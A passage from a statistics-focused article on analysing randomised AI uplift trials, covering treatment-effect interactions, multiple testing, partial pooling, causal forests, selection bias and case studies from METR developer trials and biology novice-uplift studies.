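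These estimates help show whether imbalance or dropout could have distorted a result. Suppose half of the experts quit, either from the control arm alone or from both arms. The table gives the apparent average effect if AI helps only novices, as before, and if it adds 10 points for everyone, raising novices from 30% to 40% and experts from 70% to 80%. The true average effect is 10 points in every case.

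| Who quits | AI helps only novices | AI helps both groups equally |
|---|---|---|
| Half the control arm's experts | 16.7 points | 16.7 points |
| Half the experts in each arm | 13.3 points | 10 points |

Losing experts from only one arm distorts the result even when AI helps everyone equally, because experts solve more tasks than novices with or without AI. If both arms lose them equally, the average is distorted only if AI's effect differs between experts and novices.

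Estimating effects by group doesn't fix a biased comparison. In the earlier example, the better experts left the control arm, so AI appeared to help experts by 20 points, the same as novices, even though it had no effect on experts.

### One test instead of two

Statisticians call the difference between two groups' effects an interaction. With everyone present, it is 20 points here. Its variance is the sum of the variances of novices' and experts' success rates in the two arms, each from 100 people:

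$$\frac{0.5\times0.5+0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.3+0.7\times0.3}{100}=0.0088$$

The square root gives a standard error of 9.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 38.4. The regression with an interaction term, described earlier as a way to adjust for covariates, gives the same estimate.

A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which results are statistically significant. Suppose AI had raised novices' success rate from 30% to 45% and experts' from 70% to 75%. The gains are 15 points for novices (standard error 6.8) and 5 points for experts (standard error 6.3), and only the novices' gain is statistically significant. The difference between the two gains is 10 points, with an interval from −8 to 28, so the trial can't show that novices gained more. The separate tests therefore don't justify reporting that AI helps novices but not experts. Data Colada, a blog about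 research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons why so many studies with small samples seem to find interactions.

Even a clear interaction doesn't show that expertise causes the difference, because nobody assigned expertise at random. Experts may also be older or less used to AI. The difference also depends on the task, since these experts already solve it 70% of the time and have less room to improve than they would on a harder one.

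### Why interactions need so many people

With equal groups, the average effect is half the sum of the two groups' effects, and the interaction is the difference between them. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the average, 9.4 points compared with 4.7 after adjusting for expertise. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect with the same reliability means halving its standard error, which takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half that size, its standard error has to fall to a quarter, which takes sixteen times as many.

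The next table applies this to three trials with an average effect of 10 points each, assuming they have the same standard error.

| Gain for novices | Gain for experts | Interaction | Chance of detecting it with 400 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 57% | about 700 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 19% | about 2,800 |
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 8% | about 11,000 |

An 80% chance of detecting the average effect of 10 points also takes about 700 people. The invented trial is a favourable case, because one group gains nothing and the interaction is twice the average effect. Gelman (2023) points out that detecting either one then takes the same sample size, but considers smaller interactions more typical.

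The original post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018), also shows that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such a study does detect the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too big, because only exaggerated estimates reach significance. In a trial of the median size, 110 people, the interaction's standard error would be about 18 points, so the estimate would have to be at least 35 points to be significant, although the true difference is 20.

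Follow-up trials face the same problem. Suppose an earlier trial of 100 novices found a benefit, and researchers now want to show that experts gain less. Data Colada calculates that if the experts' gain is 70% smaller, the new trial needs 800 people to have the same chance of detecting that difference as the first trial had of detecting the benefit.

### Testing many groups

An analyst with data on 20 baseline characteristics can test 20 interactions with treatment. If AI has the same effect on everyone and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Subgroup analyses are common. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) reports at least one in 76 of 189 randomised trials published in leading economics journals.

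The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests needs a p-value below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. It would also cut the chance of detecting the real 20-point interaction from 57% to 19%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those the analyst reports. The analyst ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, the next with 0.75%, and so on up to 5%. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a finding, and so does every smaller one. If the four smallest are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 3%, this method accepts three of them and Bonferroni accepts one.

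Neither method helps if the analyst tries 20 characteristics and reports only the strongest result. As with covariates, the simplest protection is to name two or three characteristics in the protocol. But *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) notes that such rules make it hard to discover strong but unexpected differences.

### Partial pooling

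Suppose the 400 programmers each attempt one of eight types of task, with 25 people per arm for each type. The estimated effect for a single type then has a standard error of about 14 points. Even if AI added exactly 10 points for every type, the largest of the eight estimates would average about 30 points, so an analyst who reported only that estimate would be overstating the effect by about 20 points on average, purely by chance.

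Partial pooling moves each estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the estimate is noisy. For type k, with estimated effect τ̂ₖ and standard error sₖ, the pooled estimate is

$$\tilde\tau_k=\bar\tau+\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+s_k^2}\,(\hat\tau_k-\bar\tau)$$

where τ̄ is the average effect and ω is the standard deviation of the true effects between types. The analyst has to estimate ω. If the eight raw effects have a variance of 245, chance explains about 14² = 196 of it. The remaining 49 suggests that ω is 7 points. Each estimate then keeps 49/245, or a fifth, of its distance from the average, so a raw effect of 38 points becomes 10 + 0.2 × 28 = 15.6.

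A hierarchical model does all this in one step and can also handle participants who attempt several tasks each. It assumes the true effects are scattered around a common average, with no reason known in advance for one type to differ from the rest. Any known reason, such as some tasks needing software the AI can't open, belongs in the model as a covariate.

Each group can be small, but there must be enough groups to estimate how much the true effects vary. Two groups, such as novices and experts, are too few, and eight are barely enough. If the true effects did not vary, chance would still produce a variance of 245 or more over a quarter of the time.

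Pooling can also hide a real exception. A safety evaluator may care most about the one dangerous task on which AI adds 38 points, and the model would shrink that estimate just as it would shrink one that was high by chance. The report should therefore include the raw estimates with their intervals. If one type stands out, testing it again on new participants is the best way to check whether the effect is real.

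### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Machine learning can search for groups that nobody specified in advance. A causal tree repeatedly splits participants by their baseline characteristics to separate people with large effects from people with small ones. Within each final group, or leaf, it estimates the effect as the difference between the arms. In the invented trial, the ideal tree would split people once, by expertise, and estimate an effect of 20 points in one group and 0 in the other.

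Wager and Athey's causal forest averages the estimates of many trees, each grown on a random part of the data. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019) describes a variant that estimates the effect for one person by giving more weight to participants who often land in the same leaf of the forest's trees as that person.

If a tree uses the same results to choose its groups and to estimate their effects, it will exaggerate the differences between groups, just as an analyst would by picking the best of 20 subgroups. Wager and Athey's trees can avoid this by using one part of the data to choose the groups and another to estimate the effects, a property Wager and Athey call honesty. Splitting the data leaves fewer people for each step.

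Wager and Athey tested the method on simulated data. With 5,000 participants, the forest's 95% intervals contained the true effect 97% of the time with two covariates and 90% with eight. When they simulated 10,000 participants and concentrated the benefit in a small group, coverage was 94% with two covariates but only 73% with eight, mainly because the forest underestimated the largest effects. This error is particularly bad for a safety evaluation because it understates AI's effect on the people it helps most.

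Detecting differences in effects is much harder still in samples the size of an uplift trial. *Unsupervised dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles* (2026) tested a forest method for finding differing effects on survival in simulated trials of 1,000 patients with ten covariates. With false positives held to about 5%, the method detected the strongest differences in 61% to 78% of trials and the weakest in 16% to 24%.

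*Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) describes a check for trials in which a subgroup-finding method finds nothing. Its tree found no subgroups in a real medical trial. The researchers then simulated outcomes with a known subgroup, using the trial's real covariates and noise level, and ran the method again. It began to detect the subgroup only when the difference in effects was twice the average effect, and found it about half the time when the difference was three times the average effect. The null result was therefore evidence only against very large differences. Researchers can run the same check on an uplift trial without recruiting new participants.

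Large samples don't guarantee success either. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) tried 17 methods on two stroke trials of 19,435 and 21,106 patients. None reliably predicted which patients in the test data would benefit more. The treatments' effects may have varied little between patients, but in that case a reliable method would have predicted little variation.

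### Testing whether the predicted differences are real

Chernozhukov and colleagues' procedure tests whether a machine-learning method's predictions contain any information about who benefits more. It does not require the method to estimate each person's effect accurately.

The analyst splits the participants at random into two halves and trains any method on one half to predict each person's effect, S(x), from their characteristics x. The predictions are then fixed, and the other half tests them with a regression. For a trial with equal arms, it is

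$$Y=\alpha_0+\alpha_1B(x)+\beta_1\left(T-\tfrac12\right)+\beta_2\left(T-\tfrac12\right)\bigl(S(x)-\bar S\bigr)+\varepsilon$$

where T is the arm, coded as before, and B(x) is the predicted result without AI. The coefficient β₁ is the average effect. If the predicted differences are right on average, β₂ is 1, and if they are pure noise, it is 0. Suppose the method predicts a gain of 40 points for novices and a loss of 20 for experts. The predicted difference is 60 points but the true one is 20, so β₂ is a third. The method has found the right groups and exaggerated the difference threefold.

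The result from a single split could be due to chance, so the analyst repeats the procedure, for example 100 times, and reports the median estimate. The reported p-value is twice the median p-value. The analyst can also sort people into fifths by predicted effect, estimate the actual effect in each fifth, and compare the characteristics of those who gained most and least. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (Imai and Li, 2022) adds a test of whether the groups' effects follow the predicted order. It also warns that machine learning may miss real differences when there are many covariates and few participants.

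Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Even if the method learned perfectly that only novices gain, testing this on half of the invented trial would give a standard error of 13.3 points for the 20-point interaction. The chance of detecting it in one split would be about 33%, compared with 57% for a test of expertise named in advance on all 400 people. Reaching an 80% chance with the split would take about 1,400 people, and more if the method learned the pattern imperfectly.

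Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the procedure to 5,551 Moroccan households in an experiment that randomly assigned villages access to small loans. The average effect on business profit was 1,554 dirhams, far from statistically significant. But β₂ was 0.24 with a p-value of 0.008, which suggests that the effect varied between households, though much less than the method predicted. The fifth of households with the highest predicted effects gained about 10,700 dirhams, while the lowest fifth showed no clear change.

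The choice of algorithm still mattered. For the amount households produced, one algorithm gave a p-value of 0.008 for β₂ and another gave 0.385. Since the result can depend this much on the algorithm even with 5,551 households, testing a few interactions named in advance is a better choice for a trial of 400 programmers.

### When the model changes mid-trial

Estimating an interaction between treatment and calendar time can reveal that the treatment changed during the trial. Suppose the provider updates the model halfway through the invented trial, and each half includes 100 people per arm.

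| | AI arm | Control arm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| After the update | 52% | 50% | 2 points |
| Whole trial | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The estimated effect fell by 16 points, with a standard error of 9.8 and an interval from a fall of 35 to a rise of 3. We therefore can't confirm from this trial that the effect changed, but the estimates suggest that the average of 10 points may not match the effect of either version of the model.

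The success rate in the AI arm fell from 68% to 52%. This fall is statistically significant, but it may not reflect a change in the effect of AI, because later participants may have had harder tasks or less skill, which would lower success rates in both arms. Comparing the AI arm with the control arm helps account for such changes but makes the estimate less precise.

The comparison with controls can also be confounded, because participants were randomly assigned to AI or control but not to dates before or after the update. Suppose the effect is 20 points for novices and zero for experts. If 75% of early participants and 25% of late ones were novices, the average effect would fall from 15 points to 5 even without an update. The analyst can compare the effect before and after the update within each level of expertise, but this requires even more people. Control participants may also have gained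 access to better public chatbots over the same weeks, which would shrink the effect even if the study's model stayed the same.

If each person takes part for several weeks, practice becomes another confounder, because people get better at using the tool. Their improvement can hide a decline in the model or make an unchanged model seem to improve. Staggered start dates help because the analyst can compare people whose first week fell before the update with people whose first week fell after it.

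Sometimes nobody knows when the model changed. Testing every possible week again raises the risk of a false positive, so it is safer to find the date without using participants' results. A sudden rise in refusals of similar requests in the chat logs would be good evidence of when the change happened. The analyst can then run a single test at that date. A gradual change, or one that reached participants at different times, is much harder to detect.

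### Contacts in the other arm

The equivalent test for spillovers compares controls who know many people in the AI arm with controls who know few. Suppose 56 of 100 controls with many such contacts solve the task, compared with 44 of 100 with few. The difference is 12 points, with an interval from about −2 to 26. If help from contacts explains the difference, 44% is closer to what controls can do without AI, and the effect of access is about 16 points instead of 10.

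But people who know many participants in the AI arm usually know many participants overall, and well-connected programmers may be better programmers. The analyst can deal with this by comparing people who know the same number of participants. Among controls who know exactly four other participants, how many of those four get AI depends only on the lottery. About 31% will know three or four people with AI and another 31% will know one or none, and these two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

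This restores the protection of random assignment but makes the estimate much less precise. If 100 controls have four contacts each, the comparison is between two groups of about 31 people, with a standard error of nearly 13 points, so it could detect only a very large spillover.

The list of contacts has to date from before the lottery, because controls who get stuck may seek out people with AI, and their poor results would then make contact look harmful. The test also can't detect a spillover that reaches everyone equally, such as AI-written solutions posted in a channel that all participants read, because no unexposed controls remain for comparison.

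### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared 57 novices' results with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The abstract reports that access made people 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, by a factor of roughly 3.5.

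People with access did better on seven of the eight sets. The table gives average scores for two sets of multiple-answer questions (VCT and HPCT), one coding task from a third set (ABC-Bench) and one long, multi-step problem (LFV).

| Task set | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
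| ABC-Bench, one task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| LFV | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

Whether AI helped more on VCT or on HPCT depends on the scale. AI produced a larger gain in percentage points on HPCT but a larger ratio on VCT. A report on differing effects should therefore state its scale. Percentage points are usually best for decisions because they show directly how many more people succeed.

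The comparison between task sets is also a comparison between different groups of people. Ten participants from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the questions in six of the sets, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding and long tasks, and each worked in only one condition. If AI helped more on one kind of task, the reason could be the task or the people who did it.

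Switching lets each person serve as their own control, but something learned from AI on one question may help on the next question without it, which would shrink the measured effect. Asking more questions also doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only ten participants. If AI's effect varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 15 points, that alone adds 15/√10, or 4.7 points, of standard error to any claim about novices in general. A hierarchical model with a separate effect for each participant accounts for this variation. Zhang and colleagues allowed for such individual effects when they compared participants' written notes, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to adjust for multiple tests.

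LFV is the exception that most needs explaining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI didn't help because every participant received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Only about 15 people attempted the problem, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Of the problem's six parts, the AI arm did significantly better on one and the controls did better on three. If AI had no effect on any part and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 26%, so the one significant result is weak evidence that AI helped.

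Both arms scored zero on one of the ABC-Bench tasks. A task that nobody can do can't measure partial help, so this result doesn't show that AI is useless for such work.

The study can't show which model helped most. Participants chose freely among several models and sent about a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They may have turned to a particular model for harder questions or after another had failed, so comparing results by model would have the same problem as ranking people by their number of prompts.

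Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through data collection. Zhang and colleagues report that it had no significant impact on the results, but only 11% of participants used it, or about six people if the figure refers to all 57. Participants worked on whichever question set had the fewest completed tasks, so the sets progressed at a similar pace and a new model was unlikely to affect one much more than another.

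## People and tasks that never enter the trial

Weights and bounds for dropout both start from a list of the people or tasks that were randomised. That list omits people who refused to take part and, in a trial that randomises tasks, any tasks that developers chose not to submit. Both problems arose in an experiment that Becker and colleagues began in August 2025 at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

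### Two trials with the same design

METR had run a smaller version earlier that year. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then allowed or banned AI for that task. For the 246 tasks they completed, the main regression was

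$$\log T_i=\alpha+\beta A_i+\delta\log F_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where T is the time the task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the forecast time without AI. AI changes the time by a factor of e to the power β. The estimate of β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20%. The raw averages differed by 34%, because chance had given the AI-allowed condition slightly harder tasks. Adjusting for the forecasts removed that imbalance.

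For the second trial, METR brought back 10 of the 16 developers and recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects. The 57 developers worked on over 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reports the results separately for returning and new developers. A negative figure means tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
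| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The two new estimates are only about one standard error apart, so the trial can't show that returning developers gained more than new ones. The change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which is more than chance usually produces. But six of the original developers didn't return, and those who did worked on different tasks.

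METR calls the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI helps. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. In a survey of participants, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

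### Before and after the coin flip

Developers refuse to take part or withhold tasks before random assignment happens. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would cut the time by 6% on eight of them and by 50% on the other two. If the developer submits only the eight, random assignment still divides them fairly, and a finding of 6% is right for the tasks in the trial. But the average saving over all ten is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 50 = 14.8%. Comparing the two conditions can't reveal this difference, because the withheld tasks are missing from both. The trial now estimates the effect of AI only on tasks that developers were willing to do without it.

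Tasks left unfinished after random assignment can bias the comparison itself. Suppose each condition gets 100 tasks. Without AI, 50 of them would take 1 hour and 50 would take 4 hours, an average of 2.5 hours. AI cuts the time for every task by 20%, so the AI-allowed average is 2 hours. If developers abandon 25 of the 4-hour tasks when AI is banned, the remaining 75 tasks also average 2 hours, and AI appears to save no time.

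METR's regression would correct this example because it compares tasks with similar forecasts. It would not help if developers abandoned tasks that turned out harder than they had forecast. Suppose half of the tasks with a 4-hour forecast really take 2 hours and half take 6, and developers abandon all the 6-hour ones when AI is banned. The remaining tasks average 2 hours without AI and 3.2 hours with it, so AI appears to make them take 60% longer.

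In the first trial, developers failed to finish 7 AI-disallowed tasks and 6 AI-allowed tasks they had committed to. Among developers who finished everything, AI still made tasks take 21% longer. That is reassuring, although this check selects developers by something that happened after the coin flips. In the second trial, the developer who finished no AI-disallowed tasks is a harder problem. The regression above compares that developer's AI-allowed tasks with other developers' AI-disallowed tasks, so the result partly depends on whether that developer is unusually fast or slow.

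When developers work on several tasks at once, the measured effect of AI depends on which minutes are counted. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent it takes 60 minutes from start to finish, but the developer spends only 20 of those minutes on it and the rest on another task. Recording 60 minutes makes the task look 20% longer with AI, while recording 20 makes it look 60% shorter. In the first trial, screen recordings and developers' own reports gave nearly the same slowdown, 25% and 24%, for the same set of tasks. Comparing the two is less useful when a recording shows work on several tasks at once.

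The finished work can also differ between conditions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that the 10 developers in the first trial who had tasks in both conditions added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task when AI was allowed. Comparing task times understates AI's benefit if the extra lines did something useful, but not if AI just wrote longer code for the same job.

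### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks the new estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. That claim is about bias, and the estimates could still be too high by chance. For both groups, the interval includes a 9% increase in task time with AI.

The lower-bound claim requires AI to save more time on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones. Developers withheld tasks on which they *expected* AI to help, but in the first trial they forecast a 24% saving and AI slowed them down. Still, the claim only requires them to rank tasks correctly, which they could do even if all their forecasts were too optimistic. Some of the savings they forecast were also very large. One developer avoided submitting tasks expected to take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. That forecast could be far off and the saving would still exceed 4% or 18%.

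The argument about people is weaker, because people can prefer a tool that doesn't make them faster. It depends on the assumption that developers who refuse to work without AI gain more from it than those who agree to. Kwa goes further and writes that uplift was large enough for developers' preferences to rule out a randomised trial. In the first trial, however, 69% of developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor METR had provided, after the study ended, even though AI had slowed them down on average. Some said that working with AI took less effort.

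Evidence that heavy users gain more is also thin. In the first trial, the only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to take about 25% less time on tasks with AI. After publication, a second developer reported over 100 hours of experience before the study began. Including that developer's tasks reduced the estimated saving for experienced users to roughly zero.

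The pay cut could have biased the result either way. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence in the first trial that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of tasks they knew best. If $50 an hour mainly put off the most expert developers, and AI helps them least, the second trial would overstate the gain for experienced developers in general.

Finally, unfinished tasks and recording errors would have to make AI look less helpful than it is, or at least not outweigh the effect of the withheld tasks. Abandoning slow AI-disallowed tasks makes AI look less helpful, but recording errors can bias the result in either direction.

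METR is probably right that the estimates are too low, mainly because of the withheld tasks. Calling them a "lower bound" is too strong, because the design doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. METR's own claims also vary in strength. The original post says the data are only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable" but also says the new data suggest "material acceleration".

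### An outside reanalysis

Soon after METR published the data, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. A hierarchical model with a separate effect for each developer gave an average saving of 7% and a maximum of 25%.

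TFD then made a rough adjustment for selection, which assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing:

1. The missing tasks save 7 points more than the average, because 12 − 5 = 7. Averaging 6% and 13% gives 9.5%.
2. The missing developers resemble the one with the largest gain. Averaging 25% and 32% for their submitted and missing tasks gives 28.5%.
3. Averaging the two groups of developers gives 19%, which TFD reports, from unrounded figures, as about 20%.

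The 12% and 5% figures give some support to the idea that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because larger cutoffs produced larger differences, and gave no confidence intervals. The cutoff also separates long tasks from short ones. A task that AI would shorten from 50 minutes to 5 falls in the low group, while one it would shorten from 8 hours to 7 falls in the high group. The difference may therefore reflect task length more than how well AI can do the task.

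METR's survey found that 30% to 50% of *developers* withheld some tasks, which doesn't support the assumption that half the tasks are missing. Suppose all developers have equally many tasks. If 40% of them each withhold one task in ten, only 4% of tasks are missing, and if they each withhold half, 20% are missing. There is also no reason to think that everyone who refused would gain as much as the most successful of the 57 participants. TFD acknowledges that the method can't truly correct for selection and deliberately leans towards large speedups. The 20% effect follows from those assumptions and isn't an estimate of the true effect.

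### Varying what is missing

A simpler calculation makes the assumptions easier to see. If a share w of tasks is missing and AI would save e percent of the time on them, the average saving over all tasks is

$$(1-w)\times 6\% + w\times e$$

The table shows the result for several values of each.

| Share of tasks withheld | AI saves nothing on them | Saves 25% | Saves 50% | Saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
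| 4% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 40% | 4% | 14% | 24% | 40% |

If developers withheld 20% of their tasks and AI would have halved the time on those, the average saving rises from 6% to about 15%. A modest amount of withholding can therefore hide more than half of the effect. (Averaging logarithms, as METR's regression does, gives 17%.)

These averages count every task equally. An employer may care more about total hours, and withheld tasks may be long. Suppose 80 submitted tasks take 2 hours each by hand and 20 withheld tasks take 10 hours each, a total of 360 hours. AI saves 6% of the first 160 hours and half of the other 200, which comes to about 110 hours, or 30% of the total.

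Worst-case bounds help little here. AI can't save more than 100% of the time on a withheld task, so with 20% withheld, the average saving is at most about 25%. But there is no limit to how much AI could slow a task down, so the average saving has no lower bound. Calculating even the upper bound requires knowing how many tasks developers withheld.

### Weighting to a target population

If researchers know what kinds of tasks developers do outside the trial, they can weight the trial's results to match. The group they want to describe, here all of the developers' tasks, is the target population. If q is a kind of task's share of the target, the estimate is

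$$\hat\tau_{\text{target}}=\sum_k q_k\,\hat\tau_k$$

where τ̂ₖ is the estimated effect for kind k. This is post-stratification with shares from outside the trial. An analyst can get the same answer by giving each task a weight of q/p, where p is that kind's share of the trial.

In TFD, the average saving of 6% implies that roughly one submitted task in seven was in the group with a 12% saving. Suppose records of the developers' ordinary work showed that half of all their tasks belonged in that group. Each submitted task in the group would then get a weight of 3.5 and each of the others a weight of 0.58, and the average saving would rise to 8.5%. The uneven weights would reduce the effective sample from 800 tasks to about 390.

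The weighted estimate is right only if withheld tasks gain as much from AI as submitted tasks of the same kind, and they almost certainly don't. The task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI belongs in the 12% group, so the weighted average counts it as saving 12% when the developer expects 90%. An analyst could create a separate group for tasks with expected savings above 80%, but if developers submit none of those, p is zero and the weight q/p is undefined. Inverse probability weighting for dropout fails in the same way when everyone of some kind drops out.

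A regression could still produce an estimate for that group by extending the trend from smaller expected savings to larger ones, but the trial provides no data to test whether the trend continues. Weighting has a similar limit with people. It could correct for having too few heavy AI users, provided that some took part and resemble those who didn't. It can't represent developers who refuse to do any task by hand, because no trial of this design observes them working without AI.

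Choosing the target is also difficult, because AI changes which tasks people do. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) describes an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI halves the time per pull request, so the engineer now writes eight in the same four hours. The old day's work took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, which is 33% faster. The new day's work takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, which is 50% faster. Under simplifying assumptions, including that people know how much time AI saves them, the gain in the value of the work lies between those two figures.

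The choice matters more when the speedup is larger. If AI cuts a pull request from 5 hours to 1, the gains in METR's example are 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value. An engineer might now build something that would have taken weeks by hand but wasn't worth that much time. Weighting towards everything developers do today would count the whole time saving on such projects, so it could overstate the gain in value even if the data included every withheld task.

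### What METR has published since

As of 20 November 2026, METR's list of research posts included no further developer trial of this kind. METR has instead tried methods that don't require people to give up AI for half their tasks.

In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers for *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while the medians on three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of people contacted by email responded, and METR warns that people who had thought a lot about the topic or had unusual views on using AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey also relies on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial.

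METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered a whole company, so it didn't depend on which tasks individual developers chose to submit. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but without a control group, that share depends on how well the researchers could rule out other causes. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the reasoning is hard for outsiders to check.

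METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the newest study, returns to random assignment but has no condition without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't withhold tasks. But the result compares two models on a single task, so it can't replace the missing comparison between working with AI and working without it.

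## A laboratory trial analysed step by step

The problems in the second developer trial by Becker and colleagues arose mostly before random assignment. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues avoided most of them. Few participants dropped out, few people in the control group admitted using AI, and the arms worked in separate rooms, which limits spillovers. But hardly anyone completed the main task, which no analysis can correct.

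Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions to work out how to do five tasks without instruction: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and the AI arm could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which arm each sample came from.

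| Outcome | AI arm (77 people) | Control arm (76 people) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (primary outcome) | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Liquid handling | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
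| RNA measurement | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

### What counted as success

Hong and colleagues defined their estimand in ICH's terms before seeing results by arm. It is the difference between the arms in the share of people who complete the core sequence, under a treatment policy strategy.

Twenty-five people, 13 in the AI arm and 12 controls, left early or attended fewer than 35 sessions. The main analysis counts them as non-completers. That is reasonable for this outcome, because someone who stops coming to the laboratory doesn't finish the work there. (The published counts imply that four of the 25 did succeed at cell culture, and the totals include them.)

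The result therefore describes what happens when novices like these are given AI and eight weeks, including those who lose interest. A safety evaluator worried about determined people might prefer a hypothetical strategy, which estimates what would have happened if everyone had kept attending. Under that strategy, the results of the 25 are partly missing.

The 25 non-attenders probably matter little for the core sequence. None of them completed it, but only 9 of the other 128 participants did. If the 25 had attended and succeeded at the same rate, each arm would have gained about one success. The worst-case bounds, which Hong and colleagues don't report, run from −17.2 to 15.5 points. Reaching either end of that range would require every non-attender in one arm to complete a sequence that 93% of attenders failed to complete.

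### Cell culture under different analyses

Cell culture had enough successes for the choice of analysis to matter. The first two rows of the next table are published results. The others are new calculations from the published counts. The ranges don't account for chance variation.

| Analysis | Whom it describes | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| All randomised | Everyone, with non-attendance left as it was | 13.6 |
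| Per-protocol | People who met the attendance rule | 17.2 |
| Worst-case bounds | Everyone, if all had attended | 0.4 to 27.9 |
| Lee's bounds | People who would attend in either arm | 16.4 to 17.7 |
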